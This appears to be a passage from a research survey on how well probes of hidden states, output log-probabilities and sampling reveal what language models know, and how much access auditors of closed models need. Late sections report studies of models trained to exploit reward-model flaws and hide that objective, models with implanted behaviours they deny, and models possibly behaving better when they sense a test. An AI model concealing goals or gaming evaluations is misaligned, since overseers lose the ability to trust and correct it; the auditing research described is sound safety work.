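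The way Gekhman and colleagues chose candidates probably widened the gap. The wrong answers were sampled from the model, so most had a high probability under it, whereas the reference answers that the researchers added had a low one. Plain probability was therefore bound to rank many of these pairs wrongly. P(True) may have had a milder version of the same problem. The choice was reasonable, since randomly chosen wrong answers would often be too easy to reject. But it means that K measures how well a score separates correct answers from the model's most likely mistakes, which is harder than separating them from wrong answers in general.

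The probe also learned from labelled examples, while the external scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as requiring an internal score that beats every possible external score, but they tested only three external ones. A classifier trained on the model's outputs would also count as external, and it might have done better.

### A model that answers YES every time

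An output can look uninformative only because the tester reads it badly. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) give an example in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They showed Qwen3-0.6B a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added negation or two swapped phrases.

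Villuri and colleagues ran 1,200 trials, using 30 logical structures, in which a model judged whether a conclusion was valid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its text held no information about which conclusions were valid. But the logit margin between YES and NO separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. A linear probe on the model's hidden states, always tested on a structure left out of its training, reached 0.964.

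The model answers YES whenever the margin is above zero, so the margin can help separate valid from invalid conclusions even when every answer is YES. Suppose two valid conclusions have margins of 5 and 4, and two invalid ones have margins of 3 and 2. The model answers YES to all four, but the valid conclusions have the higher margins, so the AUC is 1. Moving the threshold from 0 to 3.5 would classify all four correctly. In Qwen3-0.6B, the average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero, and no margin was negative.

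Villuri and colleagues corrected this by changing only the threshold on the margin. They fitted a new threshold of about 2.93 on 29 structures and applied it to the thirtieth, repeating this for all 30, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. That is about as high as a threshold on the margin could be expected to reach. If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a best possible accuracy of about 80%. Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81%. This requires no labelled examples, but the tester has to know that half of the conclusions are valid.

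A tester who sees only text can get much the same repair by putting worked examples in the prompt. Four examples raised accuracy to 81.4% and moved the average margin almost exactly to zero, while the margin's AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the trials used for this comparison. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90.2%, about the same as the probe's 89.8%. Reasoning probably adds new computation as well as moving the threshold, so this result is weaker evidence of what the model had worked out when it gave its one-word answers.

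The right threshold depends on the prompt. Villuri and colleagues tested 90 combinations of model, phrasing, answer words and option order, covering five models from three families. Accuracy tended to be lower when the average margin was further from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted to one phrasing gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on phrasings with a very different offset.

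Changing the threshold cannot fix some failures. When the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 had to answer with arbitrary letters, such as "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 for one order of the options, meaning that it ranked nearly every pair of valid and invalid conclusions backwards. Reversing the margin's sign would raise the AUC to 0.97, and a tester would need only a few labelled examples to see that the sign had to be reversed.

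In larger models, the probe had almost no advantage over the margin:

| Qwen3 model | Accuracy of text (%) | Margin AUC | Probe AUC | Probe's advantage in AUC | Accuracy with fitted threshold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0 | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 | 81.0 |
| 4B | 93.2 | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 | 92.7 |
| 8B | 84.8 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 | 94.2 |

The 8B model's text answers were less accurate than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. Reading the margin avoids this problem. The probe still had some practical value at 4B, where it gave the right verdict on 63% of the 82 trials the model got wrong.

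### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe together to diagnose a model whose text answers are no better than chance. They distinguish three regimes:

- Miscalibrated: the margin has a high AUC. The output contains the verdict, and a better threshold will recover it.
- Concealed: the probe has a high AUC but the margin's is near 0.5. The tester needs hidden states to recover the verdict.
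- Absent: both are near 0.5. A linear probe finds nothing to recover, although a more complex one might.

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic task, but its probe may have relied partly on how plausible a conclusion sounded. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the input, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with them. Many of the edits added a negation, and a negated conclusion can sound odd whatever the premises are.

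They built a maze task to rule this out. An ant starts at the origin and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left", and the model has to judge a claim about where the ant ends up. Each false position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone could not show whether the claim was true. A probe given only the claimed position had an AUC of exactly 0.500.

Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.538 and the probe's was 0.581, so the verdict was barely detectable in either. The probe's low score is a useful check on the method, because a probe given 1,600 trials could have scored high by exploiting an unnoticed cue. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587 for the margin and 0.704 for the probe.

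Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what others have called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits, but their results on the short paths don't fit that conclusion well. The margin's gain over chance in AUC was 83% of the probe's on the logic task but only 43% on the short paths.

They also had models write their own conclusions, and trained probes to predict which ones were correct. A baseline using ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it looked complete, did at least as well as the probes. When keyword overlap decided which conclusions counted as correct, the baseline's AUC was 0.870 and the probe's was 0.856. With stricter labels from two language-model judges, the baseline's AUC for the 4B model was 0.947 and the probe's was 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone can spot in the output without access to hidden states.

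### Why the two studies found different gaps

A constant offset like the one in Qwen3-0.6B cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured, because adding 4 to the score of every candidate answer to a question does not change their order or, therefore, K. A constant offset also leaves AUC unchanged. The comparable result from Villuri and colleagues is therefore the gap between the margin and the probe, excluding the text's 50% accuracy. In relative terms, the probe's AUC on the logic task was 9% higher than the margin's at 0.6B and less than 1% higher at 8B. On the short maze paths it was 20% higher. Gekhman and colleagues' figures of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma use a somewhat different measure, but the contrast at around 8 billion parameters is too large for that difference alone to explain.

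An offset that differs between candidates could contribute to it. Suppose a model is more likely to answer "True" about any famous company, whatever the question. "BMW Group" would then get too high a P(True) and might outrank "Volvo Buses". A tester could estimate this bias by asking about "BMW Group" in questions where that answer is clearly wrong, and subtract it. If K rose as a result, part of the hidden knowledge would be recoverable from outputs.

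Model size doesn't explain why the two studies' results differ. Gekhman and colleagues' models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, about as many as the largest Qwen3 model, for which the gap almost disappeared. The difference in tasks probably matters more. In the logic task, the prompt contained everything needed for the answer, and the larger models did so well that there was little room for a gap. The factual questions required recalling obscure facts, which the models usually failed to do. The gap was also fairly large for short maze paths, which the 0.6B model could only partly solve. Perhaps probes help most when a model has partial information, but three tasks are too few to establish this.

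The studies also differ in their controls. Villuri and colleagues' task required a one-word answer, while Gekhman and colleagues' candidate answers varied in length and wording. Ranking answers to the same question removes any cue about how hard the question is, but not cues in the answers themselves. If correct answers tended to be more specific, as "Volvo Buses" is, a probe could learn to favor specific names.

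Evidence from models with public training data also suggests that text answers understate what hidden states contain, especially for rare facts. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They could check which facts had been in the training text, which rules out the possibility that the models had never encountered them. For rare facts, a linear probe scored 84% while the models' answers scored 54%, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. But the probe was trained to classify hidden states, while the text answers involved no such training. A tester would also need a score from the output probabilities to find out where the difference arose.

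### Why more access can give a worse score

In principle, hidden states can never be less informative than the outputs that the model computes from them. Any rule that predicts correctness from the outputs can be turned into a rule that uses hidden states, by running the rest of the network first:

prediction = rule(outputs) = rule(remaining layers(hidden states))

Computing the margin from the last hidden state, and the word YES or NO from the margin, can lose information about the verdict but cannot add any. The best predictor from hidden states is therefore at least as good as the best predictor from outputs. Villuri and colleagues make this argument with a 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. For a middle layer, the argument requires the hidden states at every position in the text, because later layers can still move information between positions. It therefore doesn't cover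 a probe that reads only one token's vector from a middle layer.

The argument also concerns the best possible predictor, which may be far more complex than a linear probe. Suppose a hidden state contains two bits, and the model's answer is right only when they differ. If later layers compute whether the bits differ and output the result, a tester who sees the output can predict correctness perfectly. A linear probe on the two bits can get at most three of the four combinations right.

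Training a probe can also fail. Sam and colleagues report an extreme case with Llama 3 70B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. A linear classifier on the hidden states predicted whether the model's answers were correct with an AUC of 0.948. When they replaced it with a small five-layer neural network, the AUC fell to 0.500, no better than chance. The information was evidently in the hidden states, but the network didn't learn to use it. Even a linear probe has thousands of weights to fit, so with few labelled examples it can pick up chance patterns that don't hold for new questions.

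### Labels or access?

In the work on factual questions, the probe had both hidden states and labelled examples, and the external scores had neither. Sam and colleagues' experiments help to separate the two advantages. They compared their classifier, which predicts whether an answer is correct from the "yes" probabilities for follow-up questions and a few other output probabilities, with two other linear classifiers trained on the same kind of labels. One used the hidden state at the last token, and the other used the logits for the whole vocabulary. These are the AUCs for Llama 3 8B:

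| Question set | Follow-up questions | Hidden state | Full logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| WinoGrande (ambiguous references) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
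| DHate (hate speech) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Across all seven sets and three sizes of Llama 3, the follow-up questions did better than the hidden state in 12 of 21 comparisons. The hidden state did better in the other nine, including every comparison on hate speech.

With equal labels, the hidden state gave nearly the same results as the full logits. Outside Natural Questions, their AUCs never differed by more than 0.025. One would expect this if the hidden state came from near the end of the network, because the full logits preserve almost everything in the final hidden state.

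On CommonsenseQA, the 8B model was asked once about its confidence after giving its answer, and its "yes" probability had an AUC of only 0.55. The classifier trained on the full logits reached 0.89, the same as the one trained on the hidden state. Nearly all of the 0.34 gap between the single confidence score and the hidden-state classifier therefore came from training and from using more of the output, though a tester who compared only those two might have taken it for hidden knowledge.

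Extra computation probably explains why the follow-up questions did so much better than the hidden state on factual questions and reading comprehension; labels can't explain it. For each follow-up question, the model processes its own answer again, whereas the hidden-state classifier uses one vector. On Natural Questions, the 8B model's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.51 before the model was given its answer and 0.85 afterwards. The later confidence score, a single number, outperformed the trained hidden-state classifier, which had an AUC of 0.65.

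These results don't contradict the argument that hidden states are at least as informative as outputs, because the follow-up answers come from different runs of the model. A tester with full access could ask the same follow-up questions and read the hidden states during those runs too.

The follow-up classifier also generalized better to new data. With Llama 3 70B, the follow-up classifier trained on reading comprehension had an AUC of 0.90 on Natural Questions, while the hidden-state classifier fell to 0.49. With the two datasets swapped, the AUCs were 0.79 and 0.50. The hidden-state classifiers had apparently learned patterns specific to one set of questions.

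Sam and colleagues found that replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated sentences also produced useful probabilities, although generally less useful ones, so it would be a mistake to treat the follow-up answers as the model's reports about itself. They use the probabilities as abstract inputs to a classifier and do not claim that the probabilities explain the model's behaviour. A tester can use such a classifier to predict errors without learning what caused them.

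Predicting errors is also a different task from Gekhman and colleagues' task. Suppose a model gets 90% of questions about countries right and 10% of questions about villages, with equal numbers of each. A classifier that recognises only the topic would predict correctness with an AUC of 0.90, but its K would be 0 because it would give every candidate answer to a question the same score. Sam and colleagues' results therefore show that labels can account for a large gap, but not that they account for the gap in K.

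A direct test would be to train a classifier on Gekhman and colleagues' labelled questions using only outputs: the answer's probability, P(True) and the answers to follow-up questions about each candidate. If its K matched the probe's, the gap would be due to the labels and the extra questions. If the probe's K were still higher, testers would have much better evidence that the hidden states contain something the outputs lack.

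### Analogies and awareness of being tested

Two other studies from 2026 report very large gaps between probes and prompts. In both, much of the gap may come from how the researchers measured it.

*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models recognise parallel passages. The rhetorical version uses Latin sermons by Augustine in which an expert marked phrases with matching structure. Given one phrase, the model ranks the others by how closely they parallel it. The score, mean average precision, is high when the correct phrases come near the top. If two correct phrases rank first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) ÷ 2 = 0.75.

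On parallel phrases in sermons, a probe of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters scored 0.93, while prompting scored 0.18. But parallel phrases usually appear close together, and a baseline that used only the distance between phrases scored 0.98. McGovern and colleagues computed the hidden states from the whole sermon, so the probe may have picked up position. In the prompts, they shuffled the phrases to remove that cue. The gap between probing and prompting could therefore reflect the missing cue more than any knowledge of rhetoric that prompting failed to reveal.

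Two closed models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.90 and 0.91 from the same kind of prompt. This shows that a capable model can do the task without the position cue, but not that the small Llama model's hidden states contain the same ability. On the narrative version, where models had to match stories that illustrate the same proverb, the probe and the prompt performed similarly for the Llama model, both scoring about 0.35.

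*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) studied whether models can tell a test from real use. If they can, they might behave better during tests. Manek asked 11 open models to label 400 prompts, half from evaluations and half from deployment. The probe was a direction in the hidden states, computed from 203 pairs of other prompts.

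Llama 3.2 1B had the highest probe AUC of any model, 0.873, but only 50.8% of its answers were right. AUC and accuracy are not directly comparable, but if the probe's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.873 corresponds to a best accuracy of about 79%, still far above 50.8%. However, Manek could interpret only 60% of this model's replies and left out the rest. Choosing the layer with the highest AUC on the same 400 prompts also slightly inflates the probe's result.

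A badly placed threshold would also produce an accuracy near 50%. If the model leaned towards "deployment" regardless of the prompt, as Qwen3-0.6B leaned towards YES, its written answers would be about as accurate as chance even if its logits separated the two kinds of prompt well. Comparing the logits of "evaluation" and "deployment" would show whether a tester needs hidden states to detect this awareness.

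A model's answers can reveal more than a probe of its hidden states. Gemma 2 2B labelled 77.0% of the prompts correctly, while its probe had an AUC of 0.756, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 69%. The two measurements came from different runs, because the labelling prompt included a question that the probe's input lacked. Even so, a tester who relied on the probe alone would have underestimated the model.

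### The same sentences scored by prompt, probability and probe

With minimal pairs, the same sentences can be scored in all three ways. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) did this in 17 languages with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Its pairs test knowledge of everyday concepts instead of grammar. For example, "A toaster is used for heating food" should score higher than "A refrigerator is used for heating food". Some wrong sentences use a similar object, such as a coffee maker, and others use a random one, such as a wren.

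He and colleagues wrote the metalinguistic prompt by turning the property into a question, then compared the probabilities of the two concepts as answers. They also used direct measurement, and trained a probe to classify each sentence as acceptable or not from the hidden state at the end of the sentence. They regard prompting as a test of performance and probing as a test of competence, with direct measurement in between.

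The direct and probe scores correlated highly for every type of wrong sentence. The model did best when the wrong object was random and worse when it resembled the right one. He and colleagues conclude that direct measurement closely tracks the model's internal representations.

The correlation supports a weaker claim than that, because both scores may fall in languages with little training text, which would make them correlate even if they disagreed about many individual sentences. The levels of the two scores are not comparable either. The probe is scored by F1, which combines how many acceptable sentences it finds with how often it is right when it calls a sentence acceptable. He and colleagues also took the best layer for each comparison, while direct measurement has no layers to choose from and only has to rank two sentences. Still, for comparing languages or finding which contrasts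 are hard for a model, a tester with log-probabilities would have reached much the same conclusions as one with a probe.

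## What testers of closed models can measure

Testers can use log-probabilities to recover much of what a probe finds on at least some tasks, so those who have them often don't need hidden states. But companies increasingly return only text from their newest closed models.

### What the commercial interfaces return

A tester normally reaches a closed model through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to the company's servers. The API may return the text the model generates, the log-probabilities of the tokens in that text, or the log-probability of a string that the tester supplies.

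OpenAI's *Create chat completion* is the reference page for one of the company's main interfaces, which can return text and the log-probability of each generated token. A tester can also request the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely candidates for each token. The page lists no setting for computing the log-probability of text the tester supplies.

Many recent models do not return log-probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request them only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes it answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer that option. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. The November entry for GPT-6.2 does not mention them.

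Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the same narrowing across earlier models from three companies. The table combines those findings with OpenAI's rules for GPT-6.

| Model | Most candidates returned per token |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | No log-probabilities |
| GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5, in some configurations |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Requests allowed only with reasoning off |
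| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No log-probabilities |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | No log-probabilities |
| All Claude models | No log-probabilities |

Posts on developer forums fit this pattern, though they are weaker evidence than documentation. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities while Gemini 2.5 Flash still did, and a reply said this was intended. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users of OpenAI's forum found that some GPT-5 models returned a score for the chosen token but returned a server error when asked for two or more candidates. Testers should therefore check what a model returns before designing a study around it.

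The only broad count of endpoints that return log-probabilities is a year old. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent requests to all 813 endpoints (each one model served by one provider) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. Of the 710 that replied, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for between 5 and 20 tokens. These included all of xAI's models and several of OpenAI's, but also many open-weight models that a tester could download and run, so the share for closed models alone could be quite different.

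### Why a list of top tokens is not enough

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that returns probabilities for tokens the tester chooses. Minimal-pair tests need these probabilities because the tester has to score a sentence that the model would probably never write.

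A tester who sees only a short list of the most probable next words can tell which of two words is more probable only if at least one of them is on the list. After "The keys to the cabinet", for example, the list must include "are" or "is" for the tester to compare them.

Ordinary words are usually missing from a list of the 20 likeliest tokens. In the invented example "The cats annoy Tim", "annoy" had a log-probability of −9.0 (about one chance in 8,100) and "annoys" had −11.5 (about one in 99,000). Even the last tokens on such a list are usually much likelier than either word.

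Scoring the whole sentence is harder still, because the tester also needs the probability of "Tim" after "The cats annoys". The API reports log-probabilities only for tokens the model generates, and the model will almost never generate "annoys" there. The tester could put "The cats annoys" in the prompt and request the next word, but "Tim" would have to be on the list, and its probability is only one in 2,000. If one token is missing, the tester can't calculate the sentence's total score.

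Another difficulty is that OpenAI's interface takes a conversation as input, so the tester has to ask the model to continue the sentence. This turns the test into a metalinguistic prompt, so even a complete list of probabilities would not quite replace the score of a plain string.

The problem also affects tests outside grammar. Michaelov and colleagues describe a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater to use instead. A tester may want to know whether a model assigns a higher probability to "leaves" than to "water" as the filling, although neither may be the model's most likely word.

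Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) faced the same limit in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, which studies whether untrustworthy text in a prompt influences which action a model takes, such as which address it sends an email to. With open-weight models, they scored the exact string for each action. With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they had to offer a choice between fixed options instead, and only GPT-4o mini's choices separated the high-scoring cases from the low-scoring ones. GPT-4o may really behave differently, or the substitute test may have been too coarse.

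### Estimating probabilities by sampling

With text alone, a tester can send the same prompt many times and count the answers:

estimated probability = number of times the answer appears ÷ number of samples

The standard error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true probability and n is the number of samples. Testers therefore need very large samples to estimate the probability of a rare answer precisely.

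| True probability | Samples per appearance, on average | Samples for a 95% chance of at least one appearance | Samples for an estimate within 20% of the truth, 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 860 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 300 | 9,500 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 96,000 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 9.6 million |

An answer with a probability of 0.001 appears on average once in 1,000 samples, but 1,000 samples still have a 37% chance of not containing it. Its absence from 1,000 samples is therefore weak evidence that the model cannot produce it.

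Ranking two answers takes fewer samples than estimating both probabilities. With "annoy" and "annoys", the tester would need about 40,000 samples to see "annoy" five times. If "annoys" had not appeared by then, that would be fairly good evidence that "annoy" is more probable, since two equally likely verbs would produce such a run only once in 32 tries. A set of 1,000 such pairs would take about 40 million samples.

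Taking millions of samples can be affordable. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. With a 30-token prompt and a one-token reply, 40 million samples would cost about $140. But the tester may have to send a separate request for each sample, because OpenAI's newer models don't support the setting that returns several replies at once. Sampling whole sentences with a probability of one in a trillion would still be unaffordable.

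A setting called logit bias can make the comparison far cheaper on models that accept it. It adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token the tester names, before the software picks a token. If the tester adds 100 to both "annoy" and "annoys", nearly every reply will begin with one of them. Their ratio stays the same, because both logits rose by the same amount:

P(annoy) ÷ P(annoys) = exp(−9.0 + 100) ÷ exp(−11.5 + 100) = exp(2.5) ≈ 12

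"Annoy" would appear in about 92% of the replies, so 20 samples would usually be enough to rank the verbs. The method works only if each verb starts with a different token, and it compares a single position instead of whole sentences. It may also be unavailable on the models that testers most want to study. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed logit bias as unsupported on earlier reasoning models.

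All of these estimates assume that the software samples in proportion to the model's probabilities. Temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax, can change those proportions. At a temperature of 0.5, an answer with twice the probability of another appears four times as often. GPT-6 Astra doesn't let the tester set the temperature. Some systems also discard the least likely tokens. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that GPT-5 models had sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 98% of the probability. If some models still do this, an answer with a probability of 0.001 might never appear, however many samples the tester takes.

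### Models that reason before answering

When a model reasons first, sampling measures something that the log-probability of a single reply does not. The probability of an answer is then an average over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

P(answer) = sum over lines of reasoning r of P(r) × P(answer | r)

Suppose a tester asks a model whether a sentence is grammatical, and the model's reasoning leads to YES in three-quarters of its attempts and to NO in the rest. The reasoning practically settles the answer before the model writes it, so the log-probability of the answer would be close to 0 in every reply. A tester who looked at one reply would conclude that the model was certain, but twenty samples would show that its answer varies.

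So even if companies restored log-probabilities for such models, a tester would still have to sample. Log-probabilities would mainly help with models that answer immediately, and the scores of those models are also the most comparable to results from open-weight models.

### Asking for a confidence score

A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence. Researchers have generally found that these scores are too high and cluster around a few round numbers, so they have preferred log-probabilities. Hsiao tested whether this is still true when models judge texts, such as when they decide whether a summary is faithful to its source.

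The basic prompt asked the model to answer True or False and give its confidence from 0 to 100. Hsiao added a warning that the model had been overconfident in the past, and asked it to argue for True, then for False, before deciding. The test covered ten closed models and 2,700 examples of claims that a source text did or did not support. Calibration error is the gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For the older models, up to Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longer prompt cut average calibration error by 4.5 points but lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. For newer models, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, it cut the error by 3.1 points and raised accuracy by 0.7 points.

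Hsiao also compared stated confidence with scores computed from log-probabilities. Stated confidence was less affected by the task's subjectivity on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, but the log-probability scores were less affected on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Four models from one company are a small basis for a general conclusion, but testers can no longer make the comparison on other companies' newest models.

A graded score could help when a model answers YES to every question, as Qwen3-0.6B did, because a YES with a confidence of 90 ranks above one with a confidence of 60. But stated confidence is also a prompted answer, and Song and colleagues' results suggest that such answers don't report the model's own probabilities. A tester should therefore not treat a stated confidence of 90 as a probability of 0.9 in a minimal-pair comparison.

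### Checking that the model has not changed

A closed model may change between two tests, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model can run the same weights years later. Michaelov and colleagues cite a study in which the ability of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to recognise prime numbers differed by up to 60% between each model's March and June 2023 versions. Companies also retire old models, which makes earlier results impossible to repeat.

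Log-probabilities provide a cheap way to detect such changes. Chauvin and colleagues sent endpoints a single letter, "x", every hour and recorded the log-probabilities for the first token of the reply. These fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because servers process many users' requests together. The researchers therefore compared averages from two batches of requests:

S = average over tokens of |average log-probability in batch 1 − average log-probability in batch 2|

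If two tokens average −1.0 and −2.0 in one batch and −1.3 and −2.1 in the next, S is (0.3 + 0.1) ÷ 2 = 0.2. To judge whether 0.2 is unusual, a tester pools the requests from both batches, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often S is at least 0.2.

Chauvin and colleagues altered five open models in known ways, and the log-probability test distinguished altered from unaltered models with an AUC of 0.915. A text-based test with 100 algebra questions reached 0.878. At GPT-4.1's prices, running the log-probability test every hour would cost $0.14 a year, while running the algebra test as often would cost $332. A tester without access to log-probabilities can still check for changes, but at more than 2,000 times the cost.

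Over four months, the researchers flagged 37 probable changes across 189 commercial endpoints. Only three affected closed models, and none of OpenAI's 19 endpoints appeared to change. This is some evidence that models with a fixed version name stay the same, but the method was set to catch abrupt changes and could have missed gradual ones.

The fluctuation also affects minimal pairs. If the two candidates' log-probabilities differ by only 0.1, the model may pass on one request and fail on the next. Averaging the results of repeated requests reduces the problem.

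### How much access an inspection needs

Researchers disagree about whether tests like these are enough to judge a closed model, partly because they want to find out different things.

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only prompt a model can find failures but has no good way to know how many remain, because any test covers only a tiny fraction of the possible prompts. An auditor with the weights can also use gradients to search for inputs that cause failures, examine the hidden states, or fine-tune the model to see whether it has abilities that training suppressed but did not remove. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents and data from the model's development. They say auditors could work through restricted interfaces or on the company's premises, under legal agreements, to address concerns about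 leaking trade secrets.

Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and argue that it also has advantages. An auditor can apply the same test to any architecture, so a rule based on such tests does not become outdated when companies change how they build models. The test also measures the behaviour of the deployed system, including any filters and hidden instructions the company has added, which an inspection of the weights alone would miss.

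Michaelov and colleagues consider that last feature a defect because they want to draw conclusions about language models. A tester who sends a prompt to a commercial product cannot tell whether the answer came from the model or from something around it, such as a web search or a filter. They conclude that closed models are suitable for showing that some system can do a task, and for producing answers that people can check, such as proofs. They consider closed models, as currently offered, unsuitable for most research that evaluates, compares or explains models. They also warn that comparing models by their responses to prompts instead of their probabilities could favor closed models, since large, heavily fine-tuned models handle questions better.

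These positions conflict less than they appear to. Someone who wants to know whether a product gives dangerous advice should test it with its filters on, because that is how people will use it. A linguist who wants to know whether a network learned subject-verb agreement needs to test the network without filters. Casper and colleagues do disagree with Cen and Alur about how much confidence an auditor can place in a system that has passed its tests. A model that someone trained to behave well in most conversations and badly in a few can still pass a test made up of ordinary questions.

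Michaelov and colleagues' conclusion seems too strong for claims about how a named version behaved on a particular date. If GPT-5.2 fails a test in both orders and passes the control questions on a given day, that is evidence about the product people used that day, even if nobody can repeat the test in 2028. It is much weaker evidence about why the model failed.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

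Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of access in practice in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw they invented was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal its objective of exploiting these flaws.

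Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. The fourth, which could only send prompts and read replies, did not. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking unusual behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split hidden states into features that are easier to interpret.

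The result doesn't show whether access to hidden states or access to training data helped the successful teams, because they had both, though it is often taken as evidence that access to hidden states helps. Some of the training documents described the flaws, so a team that found them had much of the answer. The teams also differed in skill, and only one had restricted access. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the restricted team.

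A larger comparison in 2026 had a different result. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users' opinions or opposing AI regulation. The models did not admit to the behaviour when asked. An AI agent investigated them with various sets of tools and did best with black-box tools, particularly those that used another model to generate many varied prompts. Tools that read the models' internals sometimes helped.

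This result weakens the case that finding hidden behaviour requires access to hidden states, but the experiment measured how well one kind of agent used each tool. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent, so a skilled human team might have learned more from them. Behaviours that researchers implant may also be easier to provoke with prompts than ones that arise by accident.

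### Deeper access for selected evaluators

A few outside organisations now get more access than the public interfaces offer. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

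Neither arrangement necessarily includes access to hidden states. Testers with "employee-like" access may not get them, because a company can restrict them to some of its own employees, and an agreed scope can leave them out. Goodfire specialises in interpreting models' internals, so its work probably involves hidden states, but its selection does not confirm this.
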